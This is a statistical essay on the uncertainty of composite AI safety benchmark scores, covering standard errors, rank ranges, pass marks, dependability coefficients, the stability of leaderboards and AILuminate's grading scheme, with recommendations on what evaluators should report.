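In the HELM Safety results from October 2025, GPT-5, the best of the six models, leads Grok-4, the worst, by 58 points on HarmBench, 8 on SimpleSafetyTests, 3 on both BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, and 0 on XSTest. The average lead is 14.4 points, but its standard error is 11 because most of the lead comes from HarmBench. The two models are therefore not clearly different if the five benchmarks are treated as a sample from a wider set. If they are the only benchmarks of interest, the only error that counts comes from the choice of test items, and the lead is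 far larger than the margin of error.

This calculation is rough with five benchmarks, especially when one difference is much larger than the rest, but it uses the right error for the pair. A model and its fine-tune may share many quirks, and subtracting one score from the other cancels them. If the errors of two such models correlated at 0.5 in the study by Gringras, the margin would be about 9 points instead of 13.

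A leaderboard can report each model's rank as a range. Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on pairs of answers, gives each model a raw rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks consistent with the confidence intervals. With an interval of about 9 points either side of each score, this method gives all five of Gringras's models a spread from first to fifth. The method is cautious because two models' intervals can overlap even when their scores differ by more than the margin of error for a difference, as with Opus and DeepSeek.

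### Pass marks

Suppose a company requires a universe score of at least 0.90, and the composite has a standard error of 0.02. A model with a universe score of 0.91 will score below the mark about 31 percent of the time. If the company tested that model twice, with new conditions each time, the two verdicts would agree only 57 percent of the time. A model with a universe score of 0.96 will fail about once in 750 tests, because its score is much further from the mark.

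A pass mark requires the absolute standard error, because an unusually easy set of benchmarks can raise a model's score above the mark. In Gringras's data, the approximate Φ of 0.04 implies an absolute standard error of about 13 points, nearly three times the relative one.

Φ itself doesn't depend on where the mark is. In 1977 Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a version that does. With μ for the average score of the models and λ for the pass mark, it is

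$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2(\tau) + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2(\tau) + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Φ(λ) equals Φ when the mark is at the average, and rises as the mark moves away in either direction, because fewer models are close enough to the mark for the error to change their result. The next table assumes normal distributions and a hypothetical group of models with an average of 0.80, a standard deviation of 3 points in universe scores, and an absolute standard error of 4 points.

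| Pass mark | Φ(λ) | Models that get the wrong verdict | Passing models that deserve to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 15% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 2% | 1% |

The last row shows why a high Φ(λ) is not enough. With a mark of 0.90, 98 percent of verdicts are right because nearly every model fails and should fail. But about 2 percent of models pass, almost all of them by luck. For a regulator concerned mainly with unsafe models passing, the last column is more useful than Φ(λ).

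One remedy is to require a score higher than the pass mark. With a standard error of 2 points, a model would need to score 0.933 to show that its universe score is at least 0.90, if the company accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a model that is exactly at 0.90. But a model with a universe score of 0.93 would then fail more than half the time. With an absolute standard error of 13 points, the required score would be 1.11, which is impossible. A composite like Gringras's therefore can't show that a model would average at least 0.90 over safety benchmarks in general, though it could support a pass mark on those four benchmarks if their item and scaffold errors were small enough.

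The standard error should also be the one that applies near the pass mark. Lee and Harris note that error typically varies along the score scale, so an overall figure may not suit every test taker. On a 500-item benchmark, the sampling of items gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points at a pass rate of 50 percent, 1.3 at 90 percent and 0.4 at 99 percent. A standard error averaged over all models would be too large for a pass mark of 99 percent and too small for one of 50 percent.

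### Why G depends on the models tested

G depends on the group of models as well as on the test, while the standard error, as Lee and Harris note, is relatively insensitive to the group. Take a composite with a standard error of 1 point and three imaginary groups of models:

| Universe scores of the models | G | 95% margin between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.960, 0.961, 0.962, 0.963 | 0.02 | 2.8 points |
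| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.63 | 2.8 points |
| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.996 | 2.8 points |

In the first group, G is almost zero because the models hardly differ, even though each score is precise. In the third group, one weak model raises G to nearly 1, but the composite is no better at separating the other four.

A low G can therefore mean that the models are about equally safe, in which case no accurate test will separate them and a buyer can choose on price or speed. It can also mean that the benchmarks are saturated, as several in HELM Safety are, so models that differ in safety get nearly the same scores. G alone doesn't show which is true, but an evaluator can try harder items or stronger attacks. If the models then separate consistently, the original benchmarks were too easy.

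Readers can convert a published G to the group they care about if the standard error is about the same in both groups. If $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the composites in the published group and $\sigma_{X'}$ is that of the new group,

$$G' = 1 - (1-G)\,\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_{X'}^2}$$

Suppose a report gives a G of 0.90 for a wide range of models whose composites have a standard deviation of 10 points. For a shortlist of recent models with a standard deviation of 4 points, G would be only 0.375 if the error variance stayed the same. An evaluator should preferably re-estimate the error from the shortlist, because the relative scores of recent models may vary across benchmarks more or less than those of older models.

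### Instability at the top of a large leaderboard

Buyers and journalists mostly look at the top few models, where scores are often close. The best evidence on how stable top rankings are comes from capability benchmarks, so it may not apply to safety. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, which combines six benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

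In one study, the choice of benchmark accounted for about 43 percent of the variance in scores, mostly through differences in difficulty that don't affect the ranking. The contributor, a grouping based on who submitted the entries and on features such as how well they were documented, accounted for about 9 percent, compared with 4 percent for model architecture. Contributors use different training data and methods, so the differences between them aren't due to luck, but a reader who wants to know which architecture is best would have to treat them as noise.

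Hardy, Reuel and colleagues then estimated the general ability that all six benchmarks measure, adjusting for model size, training method and contributor. Ranking the models by this estimate gave an order that correlated at 0.86 with the original. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1 percent did. In the bottom 1 percent, 64 percent stayed.

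The top of the ranking was much less stable than the overall correlation would suggest. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.86 would leave nearly half of the top 1 percent in place. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues attribute the instability to noise in the leaderboard. But the two rankings also measure different things, because the original includes skills specific to one benchmark, which can be real, and the new one removes them. The result therefore doesn't show that only one of the 40 would stay at the top if someone repeated the same tests. It does suggest that a leaderboard can identify a strong group of models much more reliably than it can identify the best one.

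### How AILuminate turns results into grades

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark gives each system one of five overall grades and a separate grade for each of 12 hazards. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's first version, says the overall grade is meant to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system.

The grade depends on the percentage of responses that violate the benchmark's safety standard. Except for the top grade, it also depends on a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the higher of their two violation rates. If that rate were 2 percent, the grades would be:

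| Grade | Rule | Violating responses, if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating responses | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

As MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains, "Good" thus means competitive with the current state of the art, not safe by an absolute standard. An unchanged system can drop from Good to Fair if the reference systems improve.

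Comparing a system with a reference removes part of the absolute error. An unusually hard set of prompts raises the violation rates of both, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio. *AILuminate* names three sources of error: the sample of prompts, random variation in responses, and mistakes by the evaluator, the group of models that judges the responses. It considers the evaluator the largest source, in line with Messing's later finding that the choice of judge is the dominant source of error. *AILuminate* calculates an error band from the evaluator's two error rates and warns that the band can span several grades.

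The evaluator's designers tried above all to avoid calling unsafe responses safe, so it often makes the opposite mistake. *AILuminate* argues that the reference score has the same bias, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. But this works fully only if the bias multiplies every violation rate by the same factor. Suppose that the evaluator catches every violation and also flags 1 percent of safe responses, and that the reference system's true rate is 2 percent:

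| True violation rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Ratio to the measured reference (2.98%) | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Excellent | 1.05% | 0.35 | Very Good |
| 0.8% | Very Good | 1.79% | 0.60 | Good |
| 6.5% | Poor | 7.44% | 2.49 | Fair |

In this example, the false alarms move systems on both sides toward Good. They also make Excellent unattainable, because even a perfect system would have a measured violation rate of 1 percent. Adding prompts would not fix this. According to MLCommons, the official test already has 12,000 private prompts, so at a violation rate of 1 percent, prompt sampling adds a standard error of only about 0.09 percentage points.

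### What a published composite should state

Few benchmarks publish enough information for readers to do these calculations. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separates the variance due to prompts, sampling temperature and interactions. In Messing's own tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than standard errors that included such sources. At that rate, a published margin of error of 2 points would be about 4 to 7 points once those sources were included.

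The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state an evaluation's purpose, methods, exact system configurations, and uncertainty, but withhold details that would enable misuse or compromise the evaluation. These recommendations rarely conflict for composite scores. For example, MLCommons keeps its evaluator's logic secret so that developers can't exploit it, but publishing standard errors and variance components wouldn't reveal that logic or the prompts.

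Anyone reporting a composite safety score should, above all, state which conditions the uncertainty covers. Even an interval for what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy doesn't cover a change of benchmark. They should also give the version and date. MLCommons requires publishers to include the version number and to declare that results from withdrawn versions are obsolete and unsuitable for decisions. It also forbids them to advertise a result for a system whose system prompt or safety filters differ from those tested.

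Gringras proposes a scorecard to replace composite scores, but two of its features would also be useful alongside a composite. The first is the number of queries it takes, on average, for adding a scaffold to cause one extra unsafe answer. For map-reduce this number is 14, because the scaffold lowers the safety rate by 7.3 points. The second is a record of whether the evaluators preregistered the study, blinded the scoring, checked it with a second method, and tested how much the results depend on their analytic choices.

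A full statement fits in a short table. This is how one might look for the four-benchmark composite in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using published figures where they exist and the approximate calculations above where they don't:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | How the models would rank on other benchmarks and under other scaffolds |
| Benchmarks and weights | BBQ, TruthfulQA, XSTest with OR-Bench, and sycophancy, weighted equally |
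| How the benchmarks were chosen | By the researcher, not at random |
| Direction of scoring | Higher is safer on all four |
| Models | Five, in their February 2026 versions |
| Random facets | Benchmarks and scaffolds |
| Conditions not varied | Judge, judge's instructions, and number of answers per item |
| Missing results | Gemini 3 Pro left out because it had no valid sycophancy scores |
| G, with 95% interval | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |
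| Standard error of a composite | 4.5 points for ranking, about 13 for a pass mark |
| 95% margin between two models | About 13 points (plausible range 9 to 20) |
| Possible ranks | First to fifth for every model |
| Φ(λ) | About 0.04 for a pass mark at the models' average |
| Separate scores | One for each model, benchmark and scaffold |
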